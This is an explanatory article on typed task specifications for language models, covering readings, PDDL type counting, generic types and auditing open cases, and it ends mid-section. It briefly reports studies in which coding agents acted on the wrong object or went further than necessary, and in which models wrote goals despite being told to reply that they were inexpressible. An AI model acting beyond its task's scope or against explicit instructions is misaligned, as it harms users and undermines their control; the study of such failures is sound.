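# Typed specifications for AI tasks: what declared types rule out, what they cost to write, and whether they reduce misreading

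## Tasks, readings and types

A typed specification is a description of a task in which the author declares what values the things in the task may take. For example, the author might declare that a price is an amount in a named currency, or that a decision has exactly three possible outcomes. Programmers have written such declarations for decades, and people now also write them for large language models, which are programs that accept a task in ordinary language and return text, code or commands to other software. A task described in ordinary language can usually be interpreted in several ways, and a declared type can rule out some of them.

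"List our top customers" is a request of this kind. A model with access to the sales records could reasonably rank customers by money spent or by number of orders, and the two lists may share few names. *LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026), which presents a method for removing information from well-specified tasks, gives almost the same request as an example of a missing parameter. A single verb can also be ambiguous. In one case from *AgentAbstain* (2026), a study of when models should hold back from acting, the instruction was to "finalize" something, which could mean saving it or sending it.

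The *task specification* is everything the author gives the model to convey the aim: prose, types, examples and tests. A *reading* is one complete interpretation of the specification, with every open choice settled. "By revenue" is only part of a reading, because it leaves open the period, the length of the list and the treatment of refunds. A reading is *admissible* if it violates nothing in the specification. Any reading that calls for an alphabetical list of customers is inadmissible, because it conflicts with the word "top".

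*Misspecification* is a fault in the text of a specification. The text may exclude the reading the author intended (she wrote "by number of orders" and meant revenue), or it may admit an unintended reading that the model may follow. A *misreading* is a run in which the model acts on a reading the author did not intend. A specification can admit many readings and never produce a misreading if the model happens to pick the intended one each time.

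Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence*, write $\mathbb{I}(d)$ for the set of feasible interpretations of a task description $d$, and $P^*$ for the program the author intended. The description is underspecified when $\mathbb{I}(d)$ has more than one member and $P^*$ is among them. A specification that excludes the intended reading, $P^* \notin \mathbb{I}(d)$, falls outside their definition. Their example, from a standard set of programming exercises, is a request for a function that returns the maximum value in a list mixing integers, decimal numbers and strings. Claude Sonnet 4.5 repeatedly wrote a function that returns the largest number, but the exercise's tests check for the largest integer.

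Whether a request is open depends on its context as well as its wording. *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (2026) defines a query as underspecified when the query and the available context together do not determine the intended sequence of actions. "Top customers" may have only one admissible reading if the firm's reporting manual defines the phrase and the model has the manual.

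Not every gap does damage, either. In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) took 60 plausible requirements for three tasks, left some out of the prompt and checked whether models met them anyway. In 41.1% of cases they did, with at least 98% accuracy. But when a developer released a new version of a model, 5.9% of the unstated requirements lost more than 20% in accuracy, almost twice the share for stated ones. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may well be better at meeting unstated requirements, but relying on one version's defaults would still be risky.

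### Three causes of a wrong result

Suppose the list of customers comes back wrong. The model may have followed the wrong one of several readings that the specification allows. Its output may vary between runs, and this may have been a bad one. Or it may have followed the intended reading but failed at the task, for instance by writing a faulty database query. These causes need different fixes, and people often confuse them.

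*AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides the cleanest evidence for the effect of an open specification, because it varies the specification and holds everything else fixed. It took 48 computer tasks and wrote each in a fully specified version and six degraded versions, in which the goal, the context or the constraints were either ambiguous or missing. Five models ran the tasks inside four harnesses (a harness is the software that feeds a model its context and carries out its tool calls), for a total of 20,160 runs. Success was 76.5% with full information, 25.0% with an ambiguous goal and 12.5% with a missing one. Some of that drop is not misreading, because nobody answered the models' questions and a run that sensibly stopped to ask counted as a failure. Huang and colleagues estimate that answers would have raised success to 31.6% for ambiguous goals and 36.6% for missing ones,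 which still leaves most of the loss. Models don't ask often, which fits the observation in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (Li, Wu and Meng, 2026) that models given an underspecified query often commit to one interpretation.

The 76.5% success rate also means that nearly a quarter of the runs failed even with nothing left unspecified, some because they hit a five-minute time limit. Yang and colleagues found a clearer example of a similar failure. Models met a requirement stated on its own 98.7% of the time on average, but when a prompt stated 19 requirements at once, the figure for GPT-4o fell to 85.0%. Some of the requirements conflicted, but the model also dropped many that did not.

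Variation between runs comes from sampling. A model produces a probability for each possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and the software draws from those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how often it picks less likely tokens. This variation can be large. On the degraded tasks of Huang and colleagues, DeepSeek's V4 Flash succeeded at least once in three attempts 39.9% of the time, but in all three only 11.0% of the time.

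Repeated runs of an underspecified request often agree with one another, so agreement doesn't show that the request was clear. Richter and Papadakis sampled ten programs for each deliberately underspecified exercise in one benchmark. For 50% to 73% of the exercises, depending on the model and the kind of flaw, all ten programs behaved identically on the tests. Between 23% and 55% of the underspecified exercises led to a single, consistent, incorrect interpretation, compared with 10% to 16% with the original wording. Lowering the temperature does not help, because a model at temperature zero still picks one interpretation and repeats it on every run, as the working note *Agentic systems interpret underspecified instructions* points out.

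A question can also be clear and still have several correct answers. For example, a request for the fastest route between two towns has two correct answers if two routes are equally fast.

A companion note, *Underspecification and indeterminism complicate programming for prompts in distinct ways*, offers a rule for telling the causes apart: a prompt that consistently gives unwanted output has a valid interpretation its writer did not intend, so the writer should revise it rather than retry. The advice against retrying is right, but consistent failure can also mean that the model is unable to do the task. On LiveCodeBench, a set of hard competition problems, Richter and Papadakis found consistent wrong answers on 18% to 32% of the original tasks, and making the descriptions vaguer hardly changed the rate. Most of those failures seem to come from inability. A better test is to state the intended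 reading in full and run the task again. If the model now succeeds reliably, the specification was at fault. Pu and colleagues build this check into their method by keeping only tasks on which models show basic competence when the specification is complete.

There is also a formal version of the separation. Vashurin, Seleznyov and colleagues (2026), in *Specification-Aware Predictive Uncertainty Decomposition*, treat the author's intent as an unobserved variable $Z$ behind the request. Let $p_Z$ be the distribution of the correct answer once the intent is known, $p$ the average of $p_Z$ over the intents compatible with the request, and $q$ the model's prediction. With logarithmic loss, the expected loss splits into three terms:

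$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_Z[H(p_Z)]}_{\text{residual}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_Z[KL(p_Z \,\|\, p)]}_{\text{specification}} + \underbrace{KL(p \,\|\, q)}_{\text{epistemic}}$$

Here $H$ is entropy, the spread of a distribution, and $KL$ measures how far one distribution is from another. The specification term is the expected gain from learning what the author meant. If "top" is equally likely to mean revenue or order count, and the two give different lists, the term is one bit. If both give the same list, the term is zero and clarifying doesn't help. A better model reduces the epistemic term. The residual term is irreducible uncertainty, which remains even when the question is perfectly clear, as with tomorrow's rainfall.

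These terms do not exactly match the three causes, since sampling noise has no term of its own. But the specification term identifies the first cause fairly well. Vashurin and colleagues used each term to flag questions from which they had removed information, scoring the result on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. With a small Gemma model, the specification term scored 0.78 and the other two about 0.53. On naturally ambiguous questions, the specification term scored only 0.66.

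Types directly address only the first cause, because a declaration leaves fewer admissible readings. A declaration does not help a model that cannot write the query. When software enforces it during generation (constrained decoding), the form of the output is limited, but the choice among valid values is no less random.

### Why unclear specifications hold systems back

Stoica, Zaharia and colleagues (2024) argue in *Specifications* that engineers can build cars and databases out of parts because each part has a description of what it should do and a way to check that it does. One team can write a database's query parser and another its optimiser, because both teams know what passes between them. Language models come with neither a description nor a check. Without a precise description of what a model-based component should do, engineers can't tell whether it works, find the faulty part when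 the whole system goes wrong, or predict what two such components will do together.

The paper divides a specification into a *statement specification*, which describes what the task should accomplish, and a *solution specification*, which describes how to verify the result. The prompt "Solve $x^3 - x = 0$" provides both, since anyone can check an answer by substituting it into the equation. The question "How long does it take to go from Venice to Paris?" provides neither, and a model may give the flight time from Italy to France to someone who wants to drive from Venice, California, to Paris, Texas.

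The position paper by Stoica and colleagues reports no experiment showing that clearer specifications would have prevented the failures it lists. Those failures also differ in whether a type could have prevented them. A Chevrolet dealer's chatbot agreed to sell a late-model car for one dollar, and the proposed repair, a rule that a valid offer must reach some minimum price, is close to a type. Air Canada's chatbot gave a customer wrong information about a refund. If its answer had been declared as "eligible" or "not eligible", the wrong answer would still have had a valid type. Stoica and colleagues concede that an output schema captures mostly syntax and much less of what the output means.

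### Kinds of type

A type is a declared set of permitted values, with the operations allowed on them. For example, the type "whole number from 0 to 10" includes 7 but not 12, and allows any two of its values to be compared. Telephone numbers also consist of digits, but adding two of them is meaningless, so they should have their own type. Six kinds of type cover most of what an author needs.

| Kind | What the author declares | Everyday example |
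|---|---|---|
| Record | A group of named fields, each with its own type | An address has a street, a city and a postcode |
| Enumeration | A closed list of values | A shirt is small, medium or large |
| Optional field | A field that may be empty | A booking may carry a discount code |
| Named identifier | A separate type for each sort of reference, even where the characters look alike | Customer 4417 cannot stand in for order 4417 |
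| Sum type | Several named forms, each with its own fields | A refund request ends as *approved* with an amount, *refused* with a reason, or *referred* with a colleague's name |
| Refinement type | A type narrowed by a logical condition | The number of guests is a whole number greater than zero |

The sum type is the least familiar of these outside programming. It prevents the refund decision from containing both an amount and a reason for refusal, or from being empty. A record with an optional amount, reason and name would allow both cases.

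Authors declare types in several places when they work with models. In programming tasks, types appear in the function signature, which gives a function's name, its inputs and the type of its result. If the exercise about the mixed list had included a signature declaring an integer result, that would have ruled out returning the largest number of any kind. An output schema describes the fields and types of data in a machine-checkable form, and developers often write one with libraries such as Pydantic (for Python) or Zod (for TypeScript). A tool definition specifies which outside programs a model may call and what arguments each accepts. In planning languages such as PDDL, an author can declare that a truck is a vehicle, that a depot is a place, and that driving takes one vehicle and two places, which makes a plan that drives a depot to a truck invalid.

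### Slots and supplied values

An author can use a type in two quite different ways, and only one of them settles the question. Here is a typed form of the opening request:

```
rank_by:  revenue | order_count
how_many: whole number > 0
```

If the model fills in `rank_by`, the field is a *slot*. Its type rules out some readings, such as ranking by length of relationship, but still allows both of the original ones, revenue and order count. A reviewer can see which one the model chose. If the author writes `rank_by = revenue` herself, she has *supplied a value*, which rules out the order-count reading.

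In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) wrote 69 software-maintenance tasks, such as deleting a stale branch of a code repository, and varied only the wording of each instruction. Some versions named the target fully, while others used a phrase like "the old one" that matched several candidates. Across five combinations of model and coding tool, the agent touched the wrong object or went further than necessary in 55.8% to 67.8% of the runs in which it acted. Unclear targets were the main source of wrong-object errors. Declaring a slot as "name of a branch" would not have helped much, because every candidate is the name of a branch and whoever writes the instruction would still have to supply the right one.

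A task specification often has to cover cases that don't exist yet. One for handling refund requests must work for customers who have not written in yet, so its fields have to be slots, and the rule for filling them is usually written in prose. Communication protocols show how much such prose can leave open even when the typing is thorough. Protocol designers define every message in a formal notation, yet *Can LLMs help find Ambiguities in Protocol Specifications?* (2026) describes valid messages for which the written procedures either prescribe no clear behaviour or support several incompatible ones.

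## How a declared type removes readings

Suppose a specification has a set $R$ of admissible readings, and its author adds a type. A reading is *well typed* if it gives every object in the task a value of the declared type. Writing $W$ for the set of well-typed readings, the new set of admissible readings is

$$R' = R \cap W$$

Because this is an intersection, declaring a type can never add a reading, and the order in which an author declares several types does not matter. If every reading in $R$ was already well typed, the declaration removes nothing. If none was, $R'$ is empty, so the specification is contradictory and no output can satisfy it.

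A declared type rules out readings that treat an object as a different kind of thing. If "Smith" could be a customer or a supplier, declaring the type as customer rules out the supplier. If the firm has two customers called Smith, both readings remain, because both Smiths fit the type. Which readings can be ruled out depends on the types available. If only one of the two Smiths is a company, a firm with separate types for business and private customers could tell them apart.

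This explanation assumes that the author adds only the type. In practice she usually has to name a field as well, and a vague name such as `account` may introduce a new ambiguity, which would also change $R$.

### Counting actions in a planning problem

Automated planning illustrates the intersection well because the candidates are finite and easy to count. Its standard language is PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language. The language's manual, *PDDL* (1998), introduces it as the language for a planning competition held that year. An author writes one file for the domain, with its types, relations and actions, and another for the problem, with its objects, starting state and goal. A program called a planner then searches for a sequence of actions that leads from the starting state to the goal.

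In a common test domain, trucks and aeroplanes move packages between places. The domain exists in a typed version, the file *logistics domain Typed version*, and an untyped one, *logistics domain*. They declare the parameters of the action that loads a truck as follows:

```
typed:    (?pkg - package  ?truck - truck  ?loc - place)
untyped:  (?obj  ?truck  ?loc)
```

A question mark introduces a variable, and the word after a dash is its type. The planner gets a concrete action by replacing each variable with an object. According to *The STRIPS Subset of PDDL for the Learning Track of IPC-08* (Fern, 2008), every choice of objects that respects the types yields one instance of the action in a typed domain, while every combination of objects is a potential action in an untyped domain.

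Suppose a problem has 20 objects: 10 packages, 3 trucks and 7 places. The untyped action has 20 × 20 × 20 = 8,000 instances, including some that load a depot into a package. The typed action has 10 × 3 × 7 = 210, so the types remove more than 97% of the candidates.

A planner using the untyped file still can't load a depot into a package, because the untyped action has extra preconditions requiring the first object to be a package, the second a truck and the third a location. The planner may consider the other 7,790 instances, but it can never carry them out. Fern's competition rules call for both versions of every domain and require them to have the same meaning. The organisers write the typed version, then restate each type as a precondition in the untyped one. *Introduction to AI Planning* (2024) describes types as "syntactic sugar", a shorter way to write something the language can already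 express.

In a task given to a language model, too, a type removes only the readings that the rest of the specification still allows. If the prose already makes clear that packages go into trucks, declaring the types removes no more readings. The declaration may still be worth having, since software can check it without interpreting prose.

Wickler (2011), in *Using Planning Domain Features to Facilitate Knowledge Engineering*, formalizes the account for planning. A statement such as "package 4 is at the north depot" is type-consistent if each object in it has the type that the relation requires. A state of the world is type-consistent if all its statements are, and these states are a subset of all states. Wickler also proves that applying a type-consistent action to a type-consistent state always leads to another such state, so a check at the start covers a plan of any length. This holds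 because every statement in the new state either was in the old one, and so was already consistent, or comes from the action's effects, whose variables the preconditions have already tied to objects of the right type.

Types don't capture everything that limits an action. A package can be loaded onto a truck only when both are in the same place. If each package and each truck is in one place at a time, each pair has at most one possible loading place, so at most 30 of the 210 instances are available at any moment. These types can't rule out the others, because which instances are available changes as things move.

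### Goals that are well typed and wrong

Suppose the user wants package 4 at the north depot. The correct goal is `(at package4 north)`. In the typed file, `at` accepts any physical object and any place. With 13 physical objects (the packages and trucks) and 7 places, there are 91 well-typed goals of this form, compared with 400 untyped ones. Only one of the 91 is right. Among the others, `(at package4 south)` sends the package to the wrong depot, and `(at truck1 north)` sends a truck, possibly empty, to the right one. A planner can find a valid plan for either.

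A type check also misses swapped arguments of the same type. Fern's sample problem has three blocks in a tower, with A on B, B on C, and C on the table. The goal is to reverse the tower, so that C is on B and B is on A. The relation `on` takes two blocks. If someone translating the goal swaps the arguments each time, the goal becomes B on C and A on B, which is how the blocks already stand. The planner would return an empty plan, which would correctly solve the problem in the file.

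Language models do make such errors when they translate descriptions into PDDL, though the best ones now make far fewer. *Planetarium* (Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues, 2024) tests for them by comparing the meaning of a generated problem with that of a reference, so an equivalent problem written differently still counts as correct. Of the problems GPT-4o wrote, 96.1% had valid syntax and 94.4% had a solution, but only 24.8% described the right task.

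Rosa, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation*, ran newer models on 60 problems from the same benchmark, with up to two rounds of repair. They also checked whether each problem conformed to its domain, which includes respecting the types:

| Model | Conforms to the domain | Same meaning as the reference |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 100% | 26.7% |
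| GPT-5.5 | 100% | 93.2% |
| Opus 4.7 | 100% | 100% |

The percentages cover completed runs, which for GPT-5.5 were 59 of the 60. All three models passed the type check every time, so passing it did not show which goals were right. Most of the weak model's errors probably came from limited ability rather than unclear descriptions, since the descriptions in this benchmark are fairly formal and the strong models got nearly all of them right. The strong models' scores also come from three simple domains. On problems with time and numbers, GPT-5.5 again conformed to the domain every time but reproduced the reference file in only 6.7% of cases. A faithful problem could fail this strict comparison, so the mismatches are not necessarily errors.

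Finding the well-typed goals that are wrong is harder than running a type check. Rosa and colleagues used a language model to judge whether each generated problem was faithful to its description, then judged 24 of the problems by hand. The model's verdicts matched theirs on 13. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, describes the underlying difficulty as circular, because verifying that a formal specification has the right meaning requires another formal model that already has it. The survey expects that enforcing well-typed arguments during generation can eliminate one class of errors of meaning. That is consistent with the count above, where the types rule out 309 of the 400 possible goals and 90 of the remaining 91 are still wrong.

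### A request with twenty-four readings

The same counting works for an ordinary office task. A bookkeeper tells a model with access to the firm's accounts, "Bill 1,500 to the Smith account on 03/04." The date could be 3 April or 4 March. The amount could be in pounds or dollars, since the firm invoices in both. The Smith account could belong to a customer, a supplier or a manager whose department has an internal account, and the records contain two Smiths of each kind. If these choices are independent, the request has 2 × 2 × 3 × 2 = 24 readings.

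Now the bookkeeper improves the specification one step at a time:

| Step | Dates | Currencies | Kinds of account | Records of each kind | Readings left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original request | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 24 |
| Type the account as a customer | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 8 |
| Type the date slot as a calendar date and the amount slot as money with a currency | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 8 |
| Supply the currency | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
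| Supply the date | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Supply the customer's identifier | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Typing the account removes 16 readings, because suppliers and departments are not the same type as customers. Typing the date removes none, because 3 April and 4 March are both calendar dates, but it does require the model to choose one. With a plain text field, the model could copy "03/04" into the output and leave the choice to the next program, which might apply the American convention without anyone noticing. The currency works the same way.

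The order of the steps affects how many readings each one seems to remove. If the bookkeeper had supplied the customer's identifier first, the count would have dropped from 24 to 4, because an identifier picks out one record of one kind. Declaring the account's type afterwards would have removed nothing more. For a single request whose details the author knows, supplying the values removes every reading that a type would, and the most a type can add is a check that she hasn't pasted in a supplier's identifier by mistake.

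Types matter more in a specification for future requests, where the fields have to be slots. The firm may well know that every billing request next year will name a customer, and declaring the field's type as customer rules out the supplier and department readings in advance.

The figure of 24 also depends on the choices being independent, and in real records they often aren't. If the firm bills one of the two customers only in dollars, and this is in the model's input, the readings that bill that customer in pounds were never admissible. Supplying the customer's identifier might then settle the currency as well.

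### Weighting the readings by probability

The count treats all readings alike, but a model doesn't follow them all equally often. Let $p(r)$ be the probability that the model follows reading $r$ before the author adds the type. Let $r^*$ be the intended reading, and let $m$ be the total probability of the readings that the type removes. Suppose that the model *renormalises*: it never follows a removed reading, and it scales up the probabilities of the others in proportion, so that they again add up to one. Then the new probability of the intended reading is

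$$p'(r^*) = \begin{cases} \dfrac{p(r^*)}{1-m} & \text{if } r^* \in W \\[2ex] 0 & \text{if } r^* \notin W \end{cases}$$

Suppose the model follows the intended reading of the billing request with probability 0.6 (the probabilities here are invented). Few people bill their suppliers, so the 16 readings that involve a supplier or a department might have a combined probability of only 0.1. Declaring the account to be a customer removes those readings and raises the probability of the intended one to 0.6/0.9 = 0.67. The error rate falls by only a sixth, from 0.4 to 0.33, even though the type removes two thirds of the readings.

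If the removed readings had a combined probability of 0.3 instead, the probability of the intended reading would have risen to 0.6/0.7 = 0.86, and the error rate would have fallen from 0.40 to 0.14. The number of readings a type removes is therefore a poor guide to its value. A type helps to the extent that the model was likely to make the mistake it rules out, so a model that already guesses kinds well gains little from being told the kind.

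The zero in the second case of the formula is the main danger. If the bookkeeper did mean a supplier this time, perhaps to charge for returned goods, then no well-typed output is correct, but a model may still produce one. *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL* (Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood, 2026) tested six models from 2025 on 90 plain-language goals, mostly for testing video games. The planning domains could not express 45 of them, such as hiding under a staircase in a domain that covered only weapons, ammunition and health. The prompt told the models to reply that such goals could not be expressed, but each model still wrote a PDDL goal for two to four of the 45. A syntax check would have caught almost none of these errors, because only one response in the whole experiment had invalid syntax. The errors were frequent with an earlier prompt that didn't illustrate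 why a goal might be inexpressible.

The formula also gives a rough test of whether a risky type is worth declaring. Suppose the type excludes the intended reading in a fraction $c$ of requests, and the model would otherwise be equally accurate on all of them. With the type, the average probability of following the intended reading is $(1-c)\,p(r^*)/(1-m)$, which is greater than $p(r^*)$ only when $c < m$. With $m = 0.1$, a type that is too narrow for more than one request in ten does more harm than good, even if all errors are equally serious.

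All of this assumes that the model renormalises, which is not guaranteed. The model may ignore the type, or a field name such as `customer_id` may change how it interprets the rest of the request, for better or worse. Even software that blocks invalid tokens during generation can shift the odds among the valid readings, because it works on one token at a time and not on whole readings. The formula is most useful as a baseline for comparison with a model's actual behaviour.

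### Generic types

The types so far restrict the values that an object can take. A type can also restrict what a function does, sometimes severely, by withholding information about the function's inputs. Consider a function that takes a list with elements of any type $X$ and returns a list of the same type:

$$r : \forall X.\; X^* \to X^*$$

Here $X^*$ means "list of $X$". Such a type is *generic*, because the same function has to work for lists of numbers, names or customer records. The function cannot look inside an element, so it cannot change one or make up a new one. It can only reorder, repeat or drop elements, as *Parametricity* (Milewski, 2014) explains.

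Wadler (1989), in *Theorems for free!*, shows how to derive an exact statement of this from the type alone. Let $a$ be any function that converts elements of type $A$ into elements of type $A'$, and let $a^*$ apply it to each element of a list. Then

$$a^* \circ r_A = r_{A'} \circ a^*$$

Rearranging a list and then converting its elements gives the same result as converting them first. For example, reversing the list a, b, c and then replacing each letter with its numerical character code gives 99, 98, 97, and so does converting first and then reversing. The order does matter for a function that removes odd numbers. Removing the odd numbers from 1, 2, 3 and then adding one to what remains gives 3, while adding one first and then removing the odd numbers gives 2, 4. The theorem doesn't apply to this function because testing for oddness requires integers, so the function doesn't have the generic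 type.

To prove the theorem, Wadler reads each type as a relation between two sets. Two lists are related if they have the same length and their corresponding elements are related. Two functions are related if they take related inputs to related outputs. The general result, which Wadler credits to John Reynolds, is that every function definable in the language is related to itself. For $r$, this means that under any relation between elements, related input lists give related output lists. Choosing the relation "$x'$ equals $a(x)$" gives the equation.

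The equation also explains why the function can only reorder, repeat or drop elements. Suppose $r$ returns 3, 2, 1 when applied to the list of positions 1, 2, 3. Any other list of three elements can be made from 1, 2, 3 by replacing each position with the element that stands there, so by the equation $r$ must return that list's third, second and first elements. Which positions the function picks, and in what order, therefore depends only on the length of the list. If it returns three elements for a list of three, it has 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 possible behaviours on such lists, whereas a function on lists of integers could compute any integers from its input.

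A generic type can rule out many readings of a coding task with little effort. A request to "tidy this list of names" might mean sorting it, removing repeated names or correcting the spelling. No function with the generic type can correct spelling. It can't sort either, because sorting requires comparing elements, so someone who wanted a sorted list would rule out her own intended reading by declaring that type.

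She can repair this by letting the function take a comparison as an extra input:

$$s : \forall X.\; (X \to X \to \mathit{Bool}) \to (X^* \to X^*)$$

Sorting has this type, but Wadler points out that a function that removes adjacent duplicates has it too, with an equality test as its comparison. So does a function that ignores the comparison and returns the list unchanged. The type therefore allows sorting without requiring it, but still rules out the spelling reading. As a practical example, Wadler cites an earlier derivation of a compiling algorithm that used nine general theorems about functions such as sorting. Five of them followed immediately from the types.

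To require sorting, the author has to state a condition on the result. *The Specification Spectrum*, an essay on how to leave a model less to guess, gives a test for whether any element of the output is greater than the next one. A function that always returns an empty list passes this test, and the type above permits it, so the author also has to require that the output cont
ain the same elements as the input, each the same number of times. For a list of integers, the two conditions together leave exactly one possible output, and she could write them as a refinement type.

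The essay is too optimistic about such types elsewhere. It claims that a type ensuring that the dimensions match completely removes the underspecification in a function that multiplies matrices (rectangular tables of numbers). But a function that returns a table of zeros with the right dimensions has the same type. More expressive types let an author exclude more readings, though only those she has thought of a condition for.

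The proof of Wadler's theorem covers only a small formal language in which every computation finishes. Allowing unrestricted recursion weakens the result, and adding an equality test that works on every type breaks it. Python has both, and its functions can also inspect the type of an element while the program runs. A model that writes Python under a generic signature can therefore return code that changes the elements, and Python will run it because it doesn't enforce such signatures. The guarantee depends on the tool that checks the code.

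In program synthesis, where a search procedure looks for programs that fit a description, types rule out many unwanted programs but leave many others. *Type-Directed Synthesis of Products* (2015) reports that considering only well-typed programs shrinks the search drastically, and that skipping redundant ways of writing the same program shrinks it by another one or two orders of magnitude. But *Augmenting Type Signatures for Program Synthesis* (2019) finds that a type signature alone leaves too many candidates for a practical search.

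Guo et al. (2019), in *Program Synthesis by Type-Guided Abstraction Refinement*, assessed the programs such a search returns. Their tool produced up to five well-typed programs for each query, and they judged 66 of the 179 (37%) interesting. The tool required each program to use all of its inputs, which excludes the function that ignores its comparison. Without that rule, only 26 of 199 programs (13%) were interesting. A language model should do better because it can also use the function's name and the surrounding prose, but those clues come from outside the type.

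## Finding the choices a specification leaves open

In the billing example, the bookkeeper's request left the date, the currency and the customer open, and counting its possible readings started with a list of those choices. In practice, whoever writes a specification has to make that list herself. Rereading her own text is a poor way to find the open choices, because she already knows what she meant.

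### What people leave unsaid

The longer a task is, the less of it people spell out. Xu and Wu (2026), in *The Human-VLA Communication Gap*, showed 50 people demonstrations of 15 tasks that involved moving objects, and asked them to write the instruction they would give another person. They split each task into events, each with an action, an object and a destination, and scored the 750 instructions on three ratios:

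- *coverage*, the share of these components that the instruction mentions at all
- *groundedness*, the share that it names directly, so that nobody has to look at the scene to work them out
- *decomposition*, the number of moves it describes separately, divided by the number of events

Suppose the task is to put a banana and an apple in a bowl. The instruction "Put the fruit in the bowl" has a coverage of 1 because it mentions everything. Its groundedness is 4/6 because the listener has to look to see what the fruit is, and its decomposition is 1/2.

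| Average per instruction | One event | Three or more events |
|---|---|---|
| Words | 9.1 | 15.8 |
| Coverage | 0.95 | 0.74 |
| Groundedness | 0.89 | 0.27 |
| Decomposition | 1.00 | 0.21 |

People still mentioned most of what mattered in the longer tasks, but they left the listener to work out which objects they meant and how to divide the job into steps.

How much harm this does depends on what the reader can recover. Xu and Wu also gave robot-control models different wordings of the same tasks. One model, π0.5, succeeded 38.0% of the time with full instructions. Its success rate fell by 2.8 percentage points when it had to identify things from the scene ("the bin on the left"), by 11.1 points when the instruction left out the object and the destination, and by 15.2 points when the instruction gave only a purpose, such as wanting the objects sorted by colour. These models handle language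 much less well than large language models do, so the drops would probably differ in size for large language models. But any reader will probably find it easier to look something up than to guess what the author wanted.

Developers' prompts contain few instructions for special cases. In *Prompts in the Wild*, Basmov, Goldberg and Tsarfaty (2026) collected about 57,600 prompts from public code and used a language model to sort their instructions into 42 kinds. A check by hand found that about 90% of the labels were right. Conditional instructions ("if the input is empty, do this") made up 2.9% of all instructions. With 6.85 instructions in an average prompt, that is about one for every five prompts. Instructions for handling errors were rarer still, and 27.4% of the prompts had no constraints of any kind. These counts don't prove that anything is missing, since a prompt that translates a sentence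 may need no conditions. The most copied prompt, which appeared 580 times, does cover one failure by giving the model a fixed reply for questions that the supplied text doesn't answer.

Conditional requirements are also the hardest for models to guess. Yang and colleagues found that models reliably met 22.9% of them when the prompt left them out, compared with 41.1% of all unstated requirements and 70.7% of those about format. One of their examples is a travel assistant that should mention visas when the trip is abroad. Models also met 65.2% of the requirements taken from developers' own prompts without being told. So prompt writers seem to state many things the model would do anyway, while leaving out the corner cases. This conclusion is tentative because the two studies used different prompts and neither asked the prompt writers what they had wanted.

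Some expectations are so ordinary that few people would think to write them down. In an example from *Implicit Intelligence* (2026), a user asks an assistant to turn on "Do Not Disturb" during a medical appointment, and may still expect calls from emergency contacts to get through. In software, O'Reilly's *The right amount of spec for agentic development* warns that even a careful specification can cover the normal case but leave out retries, rate limits and partial failure.

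### Auditing the task before typing it

An author can look for these omissions systematically:

1. List the task's inputs, outputs, failures, state changes, timing and order.
2. For each of these, ask what should happen when it takes an unusual value.
3. Have a model read the specification, with any code and tests around it, and list the open cases without choosing between them.
4. Decide the cases that matter.
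5. Write down each decision as a numbered rule.

For the billing task, the first two steps might produce questions like these:

| Part of the task | An unusual case to ask about |
|---|---|
| Inputs | What should the model do with an amount of zero, or of −50? |
| Outputs | Does "bill" mean a draft invoice or one that has gone to the customer? |
| Failures | What happens if the customer's account is closed? |
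| State changes | Does a failed attempt use up an invoice number? |
| Timing | Can the model date an invoice in a month that the firm has already closed? |
| Order | If an invoice and a payment arrive together, which does the model record first? |

Two ordinary values can also make an unusual combination. *TestJack* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a task in which coding agents had to let a program assign values to a list in reverse order. One agent's code worked when the new values came from a separate list, but when a program assigned a list to its own reverse, the code overwrote elements it had not yet read. The questions can be simpler for a one-off command, where Ji and colleagues look for an unstated operation, object or scope.

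*Use agents to expose interface ambiguity*, a slide deck from UT Austin's *CS 378 Agentic Software Engineering* (2026), gives a prompt for the third step. It tells the model to read the code, its callers (the parts of the program that use it) and its tests without editing anything. The model then returns a numbered table with a row for each class of normal, boundary or invalid input. Each row gives a possible output or error, the state before and after, the risks to callers and, where useful, a stricter type. The prompt ends by telling the model not to choose product policy and to mark each choice for approval.

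If a model makes the choices a specification leaves open while it writes the code, the author might never notice them. In *Course intro & what is agentic coding*, the opening lecture of the UT Austin course, the agent's job is to state its assumptions and propose options, while the human chooses the behaviour that callers depend on.

If there is no code to read, the author can use the methods that Yang and colleagues used to collect requirements. They had a model extract requirements from existing prompts for similar tasks, brainstorm ways the task could fail, and look for missing requirements in the mistakes of smaller models. People then picked the requirements they considered important.

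The model's list will probably have gaps too. In *Legacy System Modernization with Coding Agents* (2026), a case study of an agent moving an old system to new code, the agent carried over the rules the old code stated as explicit checks but missed several others. These included one behind an optional parameter, one that depended on a setting loaded from the database at startup, and a filter that kept only colours with an identifier above zero. An author who knows such rules should add them to the list herself.

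She does not need to settle every open case. Carnegie Mellon's course material *Designing Interface Specifications* (2026) recommends making a specification strong enough for the client's needs but otherwise as weak as possible. The Texas slides likewise call for decisions only on behaviour that callers can see. For instance, she can usually leave open how the program stores its data.

The author can also leave some of the listed rules out of the prompt. Models follow each rule less reliably as a prompt gets longer, and Yang and colleagues found that searching for the best subset of requirements to include raised accuracy by 3.8% and shortened the prompt by 41% to 45%. But the author should keep testing the rules she leaves out, in case a new version of the model stops following them.

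Writing a specification may not help people find more bugs. In a small preliminary study described in InfoQ's *When spec driven development pays off*, reviewers who had an approved specification caught no more bugs than those without one. The specification instead improved accountability, because a reviewer could point to the agreed behaviour that the code had broken.

### One rate limiter, six builds

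The slides apply the audit to a *token bucket* rate limiter, which stops a client from making too many requests. Each client has a balance of tokens that requests use up and that refills over time. In the slides' example, a client can hold up to 5 tokens and regains one per second. From a full balance, a request that uses 3 tokens leaves 2. Three seconds later the balance is back at 5, and a request that uses 2 leaves 3. If the client has too few tokens for a request, the limiter denies it and takes none.

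The contract states these rules in prose and adds a typed signature:

```
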